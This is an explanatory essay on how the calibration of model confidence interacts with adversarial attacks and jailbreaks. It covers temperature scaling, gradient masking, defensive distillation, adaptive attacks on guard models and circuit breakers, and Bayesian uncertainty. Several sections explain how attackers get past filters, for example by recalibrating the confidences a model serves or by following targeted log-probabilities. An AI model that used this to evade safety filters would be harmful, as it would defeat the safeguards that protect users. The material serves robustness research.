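# Does better uncertainty calibration make AI models harder or easier to jailbreak?

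## What calibration and jailbreaking mean, and how each is measured

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a predictor is and how often it is right. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on 70% of the days for which it forecasts a 70% chance of rain. The same test applies to a program that labels photographs or answers questions. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse.

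Calibration is a concept from statistics and forecasting, while jailbreaking comes from computer security. The two are connected because AI systems act on probabilities. A filter blocks a message when its estimate of the probability of harm passes a threshold, and a chatbot refuses when a refusal is the most probable reply. Better-calibrated probabilities might help such a system detect an attack, but they might also give the attacker a clearer signal to follow or make the model's refusals less firm. Which effect is strongest depends a good deal on which probability is calibrated, and on which inputs.

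### Calibration and its measures

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes, returns a label and a confidence: the probability it gives to its own prediction. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated when

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

If a calibrated model makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident, and if 95 are right, it is underconfident. The probability in the formula is taken over a population of inputs, since a single prediction is either right or wrong. A claim that a model is calibrated therefore has to state which inputs it covers.

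No finite test can check the condition at every value of p. Researchers therefore sort predictions into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

Here Bₘ is the m-th group, |Bₘ| the number of predictions in it and n the total. Take a model that has made 1,000 predictions:

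| Average confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 450 | 90% | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| 75% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 5 points | 1.5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 15 points | 3.0 points |

The ECE is 7 percentage points. The middle group is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but these errors do not cancel because the formula takes the absolute value of each group's gap. Opposite errors within a group do cancel, which matters for the attacks discussed later. The maximum calibration error, a stricter measure, is the largest gap in any group, here 15 points.

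Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day tended to be overconfident, with ECEs mostly between 4 and 10%. They attribute this to the training objective. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence, and large networks have the capacity to keep doing so.

The standard repair is temperature scaling. A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by one number, T, before that conversion:

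confidence = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) ]

With two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the unscaled confidence is 98%. Dividing the scores by T = 2 lowers it to 88%. A larger T pushes the probabilities towards an even split, and a T near zero pushes the top class towards certainty. After training, engineers choose the T that makes the true labels most probable on labelled examples the model has not seen. The highest score stays highest, so the predicted class never changes. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, on a 110-layer image network that sorts small pictures into 100 classes, adjusting T alone cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

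Language models also have a separate setting called sampling temperature. It uses the same division, but applies it each time the model picks its next word, to control how random the choice is. A user might raise it for livelier prose, but nobody fits it to the model's accuracy, so changing it is not a calibration method. It does, however, change how often a model refuses on any one try.

An alternative to ECE is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, gives the example of an email that has a 70% chance of being spam. A forecaster who reports 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or hedging at 0.5 raises it to 0.25. The Brier score is called a proper scoring rule because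 reporting the true probability always gives the lowest expected score.

### Low confidence, high accuracy and good ranking

Lowering a model's confidence improves its calibration only if that confidence was too high. A model that reports 55% confidence on questions it gets right 90% of the time is badly calibrated because its confidence is 35 points too low, and lowering it further would make the calibration worse.

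Accuracy is also different from calibration. On the 100-class image task, the 110-layer network was more accurate than LeNet, an older five-layer network, but its ECE before any correction was more than three times as large (16.5% against 4.9%). Guo and colleagues also found that one network's error rate fell from 29% to 27% during part of its training while its probabilities got worse.

Calibration is easy to confuse with discrimination, the statistical term for the ability to rank. A model ranks its errors well if its wrong predictions tend to have lower confidence than its right ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can also measure how well a model separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, or sick patients from healthy ones. *Goodness-of-Fit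 Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes how a medical model can put patients in the right order of risk and still overstate every patient's risk. Temperature scaling doesn't change how a filter with two verdicts orders prompts, so a moderator who reviews the hundred most suspicious prompts each day would see the same hundred before and after scaling.

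A predictor can also be well calibrated without ranking cases at all, which matters when a safety claim rests on a low ECE. Suppose 60% of a mailbox is spam and a filter gives every message a spam probability of 60%. The filter is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it gives a lottery scam and a letter from the bank the same score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, use a predictor of this kind to argue that calibration measures should be used only to diagnose faults during development, not to judge how good a system's probabilities are. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) compares classifiers empirically, and the one that always predicts the base rate had an average rank of about 2 for calibration and about 21 for discrimination.

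The Brier score does catch the useless filter, because it contains both properties. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) sets out the decomposition:

Brier score = variance of the outcome − sharpness + lack of calibration

Sharpness is the share of the outcome's variance that the predictions explain. The constant filter has no sharpness and no calibration error, so its Brier score equals the variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Another filter from Roitman's guide gives 500 messages a spam probability of 95%, and 400 of them are spam. It gives another 500 a probability of 5%, and 200 of them are spam. Its Brier score is about 0.27, worse than the constant filter's. Replacing its two stated probabilities with the true frequencies, 80% and 40%, lowers the score to 0.20. Relabelling can't improve the constant filter's score because its stated probability already matches the true frequency.

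If one prompt in a hundred is harmful, a safety filter that assigns every prompt a 1% probability of harm has an ECE of zero but lets every attack through.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

Research on attacks began with classifiers too. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, which is an input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance D(x, x′) from a natural input x is below a small limit ε. For images, the limit is often the most that any pixel may change, commonly 8 steps on a scale of 255. A change that small doesn't affect what the picture shows, so the correct label stays the same. For text, *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues,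 2024) notes that it is hard to measure whether a change of wording is imperceptible, and researchers use substitute measures of distance.

The limit does not apply to jailbreaks. *Jailbroken (2023)* defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic response to a forbidden prompt P by submitting a modified prompt P′, and the definition does not limit how much P′ may differ from P. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why a limit would make little sense. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog does not count as an attack on an image classifier, because the correct label changes too. But a harmful reply is unacceptable whatever prompt produced it, so the attacker may write anything, at any length.

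A successful jailbreak is also harder to recognise than a misclassified image. Researchers can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and they usually have another language model judge the response. Attackers also search differently. They can compute how to change each pixel to fool an image classifier, but prompts consist of discrete words, and Rando and colleagues observe that the best jailbreaks often come from human experts. So although experiments on images and small text classifiers can show how confidence and attacks interact inside a model, they do not measure jailbreaks.

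### Counting successful attacks

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge rates as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how poorly that rate can reflect how well a jailbreak works.

Some of the drift comes from the judge. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

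TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues take two systems that both give way half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because its mistakes fall differently on the two, the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%, and one system looks safer than the other for no reason except the judge. A defence that changes the style of a model's replies could produce the same effect.

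The rule for counting successes matters even more. In one published comparison on Meta's Llama 2 chat model, one attack method had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues found that for the higher figure, an attack in effect counted as successful if any of 392 replies to a request succeeded, while the lower figure was based on a single reply per request. If each reply has probability p of complying, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A model that complies 1% of the time therefore has an attack success rate of 1% if each attack is one try, and 98% if each attack is 392 tries.

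The success rate also depends on the test requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten supposedly forbidden prompts about political activity from a well-known evaluation and judged that a reply to only one of them would clearly violate the policy in question. When a test set is full of such prompts, a high success rate is weak evidence of danger.

Some researchers instead measure the effort needed to find a jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Davies reports that every system tested could be broken with a universal jailbreak, one that works across the many interactions a harmful project would need. For some models, however, the time needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Success rates would not show this improvement, because they would be 100% in both cases.

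These numbers also depend on the attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been completely specified. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this standard to 12 published defences for language models. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A result obtained only with old, fixed attacks, including any result about calibration, is therefore weak evidence of security.

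### Four confidences in one system

A deployed chatbot has at least four confidences that someone might want to calibrate, some of them in separate models, whereas an image classifier has only one per picture. One of the chatbot's is the confidence of its guard model, a classifier that screens prompts or replies for harmful content.

| Confidence in | How researchers read it | What counts as right |
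|---|---|---|
| An answer to a question | The probability of the answer's words, or the share of repeated samples that agree | The answer is true |
| The decision to refuse | The share of repeated replies that refuse, or the probability of the words that open a refusal | The request was one the model should refuse |
| A guard model's verdict of harm | The relative scores of words such as "safe" and "unsafe" | The verdict matches a human label |
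| A claim, as stated in words | The number or phrase in the reply, such as "I am 85% sure" | The claim is true |

The guard's confidence is closest to the textbook case. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) converts the guard's raw scores for its two possible verdict words into probabilities that add up to one. ECE then applies unchanged.

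The definition is harder to apply to refusal, because a chatbot that samples its replies refuses as often as its probability of refusing. Suppose a model assigns a calibrated 90% probability that a request is harmful. If it refuses with exactly that probability, it complies one time in ten. A guard with the same estimate can apply a threshold and block the request every time. The system's security therefore depends on how the designer uses the probability, which calibration doesn't measure.

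Whether better calibration helps or hinders an attacker may therefore differ between rows of the table, so each row has to be considered separately. A developer could train a chatbot to give well-calibrated percentages about history and geography without changing any of its refusals. Fitting a temperature to the guard does not change the chatbot behind it.

### The average input and the worst input

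Calibration is an average over a set of inputs, but security depends on the worst input an attacker can find. This difficulty applies to all four rows.

A guard's overall expected calibration error (ECE) can stay low even when it misses every attack. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on 10,000 ordinary prompts, and then receives 100 harmful attacks and passes each one as safe with 95% confidence. Its ECE on the attacks alone is 95 percentage points. Over all 10,100 prompts, its ECE is only (100 × 0.95) / 10,100, or about 0.94 percentage points.

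The maximum calibration error does not solve this problem, because the attacks share a group with ordinary prompts. If 5,000 ordinary prompts also received 95% confidence, the gap in that group would be 1.9 points. The attacks can even improve the ECE. Suppose the guard was slightly underconfident on those 5,000 prompts and was right 97% of the time instead of 95%. Its ECE would be 1 point without the attacks and about 0.05 with them, because the overconfident errors cancel the underconfident successes within the group.

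Larger random samples help only a little. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so the corresponding measure of security is the maximum loss over all the inputs the attacker could choose. For most models nobody can compute that maximum exactly, so researchers estimate it by attacking as hard as they can.

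Liu and colleagues computed ECE separately on attacks and found that guard models were poorly calibrated under jailbreaks. This separate figure is far more informative than the pooled one, but it holds only for the attacks in the test set. Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling and related methods assume that the examples used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as those that arrive later. An adaptive attacker chooses inputs after the defender has fitted the correction, and has every reason to choose ones that the fitting set did not contain.

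## What recalibrating a finished model changes for an attacker

A developer who finds a safety filter overconfident can apply temperature scaling to the finished model. This doesn't change the model's top-ranked verdict on any input, so every input it misclassified before is still misclassified. But scaling can change how easily an attacker finds such an input, because many automated attacks use the model's confidence as a guide. These attacks work well when confidence is moderate and often fail when it is extreme. An attacker who can read the model's scores can usually rescale them too, so leaving the model miscalibrated offers little protection.

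### Why the verdict stays the same

Suppose a model gives class 1 a higher raw score than class 2, so that z₁ > z₂. Dividing both by the same positive number T keeps the order. So does the exponential function, and the last step divides both results by the same total:

exp(z₁ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T) > exp(z₂ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The class with the highest score has the highest probability at every temperature. An adversarial example is an input for which a wrong class has the highest score, so changing the temperature doesn't change which inputs are adversarial examples.

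*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only method applying a linear formula to the scores that never changes the predicted class. Matrix scaling, which Guo and colleagues also tried, can change it because it multiplies the scores by a fitted matrix and adds a constant to each. Engineers fit the matrix and constants to ordinary labelled data, so matrix scaling could correct some adversarial examples by luck and create others.

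The proof also covers a chatbot that always picks the most probable next word. Rescaling doesn't change which word is most probable, so the chatbot writes the same reply at every temperature, and a jailbreak that worked before still works. Rescaling changes how often a chatbot refuses only if the chatbot samples its words.

### Fixed thresholds

Rescaling can, however, change what gets through a filter that blocks prompts above a fixed probability of harm.

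For a filter with two verdicts, let the harm score z be the raw score for "unsafe" minus the raw score for "safe". The probability of harm is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), so a prompt with a harm score of −1.2 has a probability of 0.23. Dividing the score by T = 2 changes it to −0.6 and raises the probability to 0.35. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes the prompt both before and after this change, but one with a threshold of 0.3 passes it before and blocks it after.

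If that prompt was an attack, calibration seems to have stopped it. But the developer could have blocked the same prompts by keeping the old probabilities and lowering the threshold from 0.3 to about 0.155. Either change also blocks every harmless prompt whose old probability was between 0.155 and 0.3. With a high threshold, the effect reverses. Calibration lowers a probability of 0.8 to 0.67, so a filter that blocks only above 0.7 now lets that prompt through.

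Calibration makes it easier to choose a sensible threshold. If missing a harmful prompt counts as a loss of 7 and blocking a harmless one as a loss of 3, the filter should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3, provided that the probabilities are accurate. But rescaling the probabilities doesn't change how a filter with two verdicts ranks prompts. With three or more verdicts, it can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence, although the top verdict on each stays the same.

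### How extreme confidence hides the search signal

An attacker trying to fool a text classifier rarely knows in advance which words matter. A typical automated attack tries small edits, checks how much each one lowers the model's confidence in the right label, and builds on the edits that lower it most. With access to the model's weights, the attacker can get the same information by computing a gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the input changes.

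Suppose the right class leads the wrong one by 4 points of raw score, and an edit cuts the lead to 3. The edit has closed a quarter of the gap, but how much of that shows in the confidence depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Confidence before the edit | Confidence after the edit | Visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 95.3% | 2.9 points |
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | none |
| 1,000 | 50.100% | 50.075% | 0.025 points |

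In the second row, both confidences are so close to 100% that standard computer arithmetic rounds them to the same number. In the third row, the useful edit is hard to tell from a useless one. Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the signal an attack search follows is hidden but the model's weakness remains.

The raw scores still contain the information, with the second row's lead falling from 400 to 300. An attacker who can read those scores only has to divide them by a suitable number. Probabilities can also be enough, since Mattei and Loureiro show that raising each class's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one gives the same probabilities as dividing the raw scores by T. This method needs probabilities with enough digits, so it doesn't work if a service reports only "100%".

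Calibration can produce extreme confidence. Mattei and Loureiro show that if a model makes no mistakes on the examples used to fit the temperature, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every prediction towards certainty. A developer who calibrates a filter on a small or easy set could therefore accidentally make it look resistant to attack. One remedy Mattei and Loureiro mention is to forbid temperatures below 1, so that calibration can never raise confidence.

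### Text classifiers that only looked robust

Raina and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. In their main experiment they fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative, and ran four published attacks on it. Three of the attacks (BAE, TextFooler and PWWS) replace words, and the fourth, DeepWordBug, alters characters. The researchers then changed nothing but the temperature. One version of the model had an average confidence of 99.98% and another 50.00007%, compared with 97% for the original. All three labelled 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, since rescaling can't change a label. Their accuracy under attack was very different:

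| Version of the model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.4% | 20.1% |
| Made underconfident | 31.2% | 21.0% | 25.2% | 32.2% |
| Made overconfident | 37.7% | 54.4% | 59.3% | 65.6% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated by the attacker | 31.4% | 17.8% | 20.5% | 21.6% |

Under the PWWS attack, the model's accuracy rose from 20.4% to 59.3% when the researchers made it overconfident, and fell back to 20.5% when the attacker recalibrated it. To recalibrate it, the attacker fits a temperature on ordinary labelled reviews, as a developer would, and uses it to rescale a private copy of the model's outputs. The attacker then runs the search against the rescaled confidences and submits the resulting reviews to the original model. The original misclassifies the same reviews as the rescaled version because rescaling doesn't change the label given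 to any input.

The standard fitting procedure failed to find a good temperature for the underconfident model, so Raina and colleagues searched for the temperature at which one attack was most effective. This lowered accuracy under PWWS from 25.2% to 20.9%. The search takes many similar queries, which a commercial service might notice and block. Ordinary calibration is much harder to detect because it needs only the model's predictions on normal text.

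The researchers also checked that the search signal was the cause. PWWS and TextFooler both begin by ranking the words of a review by their influence on the output. The rankings from the original model and its overconfident version had an average correlation of only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A ranking by loss of confidence would not change at all with two classes and unlimited numerical precision, so rounding near 100% probably explains much of the difference.

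Training can also make a model extremely confident by accident. Raina and colleagues were testing a new form of adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to be hard for it. The resulting model's confidence averaged 99.97%, and its accuracy under PWWS was 61.1%. They traced the overconfidence to a step that rescales every training update to the same length. Adding that step to ordinary training, without adversarial examples, gave 53.0% accuracy under PWWS. Recalibration cut the first model's accuracy to 23.1% and the second's to 21.4%. Older forms of adversarial training without the step gave smaller gains, with one reaching 26.7% under PWWS, but these gains remained after recalibration.

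The illusory gain in robustness varied by dataset. Making the model overconfident raised its accuracy under the PWWS attack from 42% to 88% on news articles, but only from 12% to 29% on tweets sorted by emotion. Two other small models, BERT and RoBERTa, behaved much like DeBERTa on the film reviews.

Calibrating one of these overconfident models makes its measured robustness collapse. The model does become easier to attack for someone who runs a standard tool and reads the served confidences, but calibration makes almost no difference to an adaptive attacker who can rescale the scores. An attacker who can't see useful scores falls between the two. Raina and colleagues found adversarial reviews using the original model, then submitted them to the overconfident model from the new adversarial training. Its accuracy under PWWS was 50%, compared with 23% when the attacker recalibrated the model's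 scores. Hiding the signal can therefore make attacks harder for an outsider, but a developer can also do that by withholding the scores, without making them inaccurate.

These experiments used classifiers with 100 to 200 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. The classifiers choose from a short list of labels and never refuse anything.

### Defensive distillation

Security researchers had seen the same illusion in image models almost a decade earlier. In a proposed defence called defensive distillation, the defender trained one network with its scores divided by a large T, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second network with the same division. The defender removed the division before using the second network. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the method mitigated two well-known attacks.

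Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why. Training rewards a network for confident correct answers. If its scores are divided by 100 during training, the network learns to make them about 100 times larger, so it is extremely overconfident once the division is removed. In a test on handwritten digits, the average total size of a network's scores rose from 5.8 to 482. An established attack, which tries to make the network misread a digit as a chosen wrong one, then succeeded on only 0.45% of images.

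Carlini and Wagner put the division by T back into the attacker's calculation and made two other small changes. The attack now succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time against an ordinary network, so the defence had added no security. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) presented three new attacks that always succeeded on both kinds of network. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant to address its failures.

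The same pattern appears in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025). Xuan and colleagues trained image classifiers at various temperatures, then removed the division by temperature before attacking them. On a standard set of small images, raising the training temperature from 1 to 100 increased one network's accuracy under a common gradient-based attack from 0 to 94%, but under Carlini and Wagner's attack only from 19% to 37%. A gap that wide between two attacks with the same limit on pixel changes is a typical sign of gradient masking. Xuan and colleagues attribute the larger gain partly to weak gradients, and they concede that their models do not resist targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label.

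### Training at a high temperature

Some of the benefit remains after the masking is removed. Raina and colleagues trained their film-review classifier at a temperature of 200 (dividing its scores by 200), without the second network that distillation uses. Its accuracy under the PWWS attack was 61.0% when the attacker used the served confidences and 31.5% after the attacker recalibrated them. The comparable model trained at a temperature of 1 had 21.4% accuracy after the same recalibration, so about 10 of the apparent 40 points of improvement were real. The gains under the other three attacks ranged from 3 to 14 points, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point.

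Training at a high temperature differs from calibration, although both divide the logits by a temperature. It changes what the network learns, and therefore which inputs it gets wrong, whereas fitting a temperature after training leaves the weights unchanged. It also isn't meant to produce accurate probabilities, and the finished network is badly overconfident until someone calibrates it separately. A developer could reasonably train at a high temperature for robustness and then fit a temperature for calibration, and the second step would not undo the first.

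The reason it helps is less clear. Raina and colleagues suggest that training pushes the scores of different classes further apart, so an attacker has to change them more to flip the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying all the scores of a finished model also pushes them apart but doesn't protect any input. The network must also learn to respond differently to altered text. The researchers leave a rigorous explanation to future work.

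The gains are not universal either. On news articles, training at a temperature of 20 lowered accuracy under the PWWS attack from 43% to 38%. With only about a tenth of the training articles, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under the attack from 42% to 50%. The researchers have no explanation for the difference.

In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) compared the method with six other defences on a wider range of tasks, and it performed much better than the others on most of them. For DeBERTa on film reviews, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 9.9% to 47.8%. On two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, the method added only about one point. Wang and Lin report no attacks with recalibrated scores, however. In the earlier experiments by Raina and colleagues, recalibration cut the high-temperature model's accuracy under TextFooler from 57% to 27%, so much of the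 gain that Wang and Lin found may also be masking.

### Evidence from large language models

Raina and colleagues left large language models to future work, as did Wang and Lin a year later. The direct test would rescale a chatbot's output scores and count jailbreaks before and after, with attackers who know about the change. More recent studies come close to answering parts of the question, but they don't run this test.

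Extreme confidence in a refusal should hide less from automated jailbreak searches than extreme confidence in a label hides from an attack on a film-review classifier. An attack that only tries to make the right label less likely often follows the logarithm of that label's probability, which is almost flat near 100%. An attack that aims for a particular wrong output can instead follow the logarithm of that output's probability, which does not flatten. In the earlier example with T = 0.01, the edit raises this logarithm from about −400 to −300. Automated jailbreak searches on models with public weights often work this way, by trying to make an agreeable opening more probable. Xuan and colleagues' failure against targeted attacks fits this explanation. A person who writes jailbreaks by hand and reads only the replies does not use these probabilities at all.

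Failed searches for attacks have nevertheless made language-model defences look stronger than they were. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-examined a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. In the original tests, an attack that alters the numerical form of the prompt inside the model succeeded 15.7% of the time on one model and 9.6% on another. A better search procedure and starting point raised these rates to 57% and 52%, and checking up to 20 replies per request raised both to 100%. Only the first increase looks like an effect of gradient masking, because the second comes partly from counting more tries. Schwinn and Geisler did not vary calibration, and their attack requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used on a chatbot that people can reach only through a website.

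An attacker may still get a confidence signal when the scores are withheld. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) introduced attacks on language models used as classifiers, in which the attacker asks the model how confident it is and uses the answers to search for inputs that fool it. If those stated confidences follow the model's real uncertainty, better calibration could help the attacker. But in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o was better than the other models at stating its confidence and also harder to fool with word substitutions. GPT-4o differs from the other models in far more than calibration, so the comparison can't isolate calibration's effect.

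A similar problem affects *JevAdvBench* (2026), which attacks Jev, a decision model trained to give calibrated confidence. Familiar wording edits barely affect Jev, so calibrated training is at least compatible with resistance to them. The benchmark then tests a stronger attacker, who writes the description of the situation Jev must decide on. It also tests whether a rule of acting only on confident decisions still works under attack.

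*Attention Slipping* (2025) reduced jailbreaks by lowering a temperature applied to attention rather than to the output. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier words in a text, and a lower temperature concentrates the weight on fewer words. Against attackers who knew the defence, the average attack success rate across four chat models fell from 42% at the normal setting of 1 to 34% at 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Two of the models were already hard to attack and stayed so at every setting. Unlike dividing the finished scores by a fitted number, changing attention can change their order, so the model can refuse a request that it would otherwise have answered.

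## The argument that perfect uncertainty would expose every attack

Temperature scaling changes all of a model's confidences by the same rule, so it can't single out attacks. A defender would gain more from a model whose confidence fell on exactly those inputs that its training had not prepared it for. If every attack is such an input, better uncertainty makes a model harder to attack, and perfect uncertainty makes it safe. Set out in full, the argument runs:

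1. An attack works by moving an input to a region where the model lacks knowledge.
2. A model with perfect uncertainty has low confidence throughout that region.
3. A system can reject any input on which its model has low confidence.
4. Therefore a system with such a model can reject every attack.

For image classifiers, a version of this argument is a theorem. The difficulty lies in building a model that meets its conditions.

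### Ignorance and ambiguity

The argument depends on epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and which more data would reduce. A scrawled digit that could be a 1 or a 7 causes a different kind of uncertainty, which remains however many digits the model has seen. A single network's confidence reflects both kinds without separating them.

A Bayesian neural network can separate them. Ordinary training produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes. Bayesian training produces a probability distribution over many possible sets, and the prediction is the average over all of them. Near the training data the possible networks agree, because they all have to fit the same examples. Far from it they can differ, and the amount of disagreement measures the epistemic uncertainty:

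epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each network's prediction)

H is entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits when one class gets 100% to 1 bit for an even split. Suppose the average prediction for a picture is 50% cat and 50% dog. If every network gives 50% for each, both terms are 1 bit and the epistemic uncertainty is zero, because the networks all give the same ambiguous prediction. If half the networks give 100% cat and half give 100% dog, the second term is zero and the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit.

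### The theorem

Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, prove that an idealised Bayesian network has no adversarial examples. They define an adversarial example as either an input far from the training data that the network still classifies confidently, or a confidently classified input altered slightly so that the network gives a different and equally confident answer. With two classes and a tolerance ε of 0.1, "confident" means a probability above 90% or below 10%.

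The network has to meet two conditions:

- **The right invariances.** Its output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, such as shifting a picture sideways. It labels every training example, and every transformed version of one, correctly and with certainty.
- **Uncertainty that rises fast enough.** Around each of these known points there is a small ball in which the network is confident. Everywhere outside the balls, its epistemic uncertainty exceeds H(ε), which is 0.47 bits when ε is 0.1.

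In the proof, the network's output is continuous, so it can't jump from certainty to doubt at a known point. Each known point therefore has a ball around it in which the probability of its label stays above 90%, and no alteration that stays inside the ball changes the answer. Outside the balls, the epistemic uncertainty is above 0.47 bits. The entropy of the average prediction is at least as large as the epistemic uncertainty, so the probability must lie between 10% and 90%, which means that the network is not confident. No input is therefore adversarial, because it either lies inside a ball and gets the label of a known point, or lies outside and gets a low-confidence answer.

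The proof depends mainly on the requirement about uncertainty, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge this. They show that a network of this kind would have no adversarial examples, but not that one exists, and they note that some Bayesian models raise their uncertainty too slowly or not at all. The proof also uses the network's own confidence to set the size of each ball. If a ball were large enough to include pictures of another class, the network would confidently mislabel them, but the definition would not count them as adversarial.

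The invariances are there to guarantee coverage, the share of valid inputs that the model accepts. Without that requirement the theorem would be trivial, because a lookup table that rejects everything except its training examples has no adversarial examples either. Gal and Smith illustrate this with the artificial task of telling apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million such points and still found adversarial examples on the spheres themselves. An ideal Bayesian network that is invariant to rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, since rotations produce all the others. Without the invariance it would still be safe, but it would reject nearly every point it had not seen.

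Full coverage requires every valid input to be a transformation of some training example. Nobody can list all the transformations that leave a photograph's label unchanged, but Gal and Smith argue that existing networks must have learned many of them, because the networks are accurate and confident on ordinary test images. However, this is evidence about average inputs, which are not the ones an attacker chooses.

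They also tested a nearly ideal Bayesian network. Its distribution over weights came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that researchers treat as the gold standard but that is too slow for large networks. On synthetic images of digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attack changed an ordinary network's label for 52% of images and the Bayesian network's label for 14%. Random noise of the same size changed 3% and 10% of labels, respectively. The attack was therefore only slightly more effective than noise against the Bayesian network, whose entropy rose on the altered images, as the theorem requires.

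Dropout, an approximation that takes less computation, did less well. It switches off random parts of a network on each run and measures uncertainty by how much the runs disagree. Gal and Smith found "holes" in this measure, regions far from the training data where the dropout network was still confident. They searched for these holes and produced meaningless images that the network usually classified with more than 90% confidence. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes.

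### Attacks on real Bayesian networks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) tested whether Bayesian networks resist attackers who have full access to the model. They trained networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, dropout, and two forms of variational inference, which replaces the true distribution over weights with a simpler one. The images were handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour pictures in ten classes from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The attack took 40 steps, each in the direction that most damaged the averaged prediction.

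| Images | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Digits | Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Clothing | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Clothing | Ordinary | 92.3% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dropout | 94.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.5% | 4.7% |

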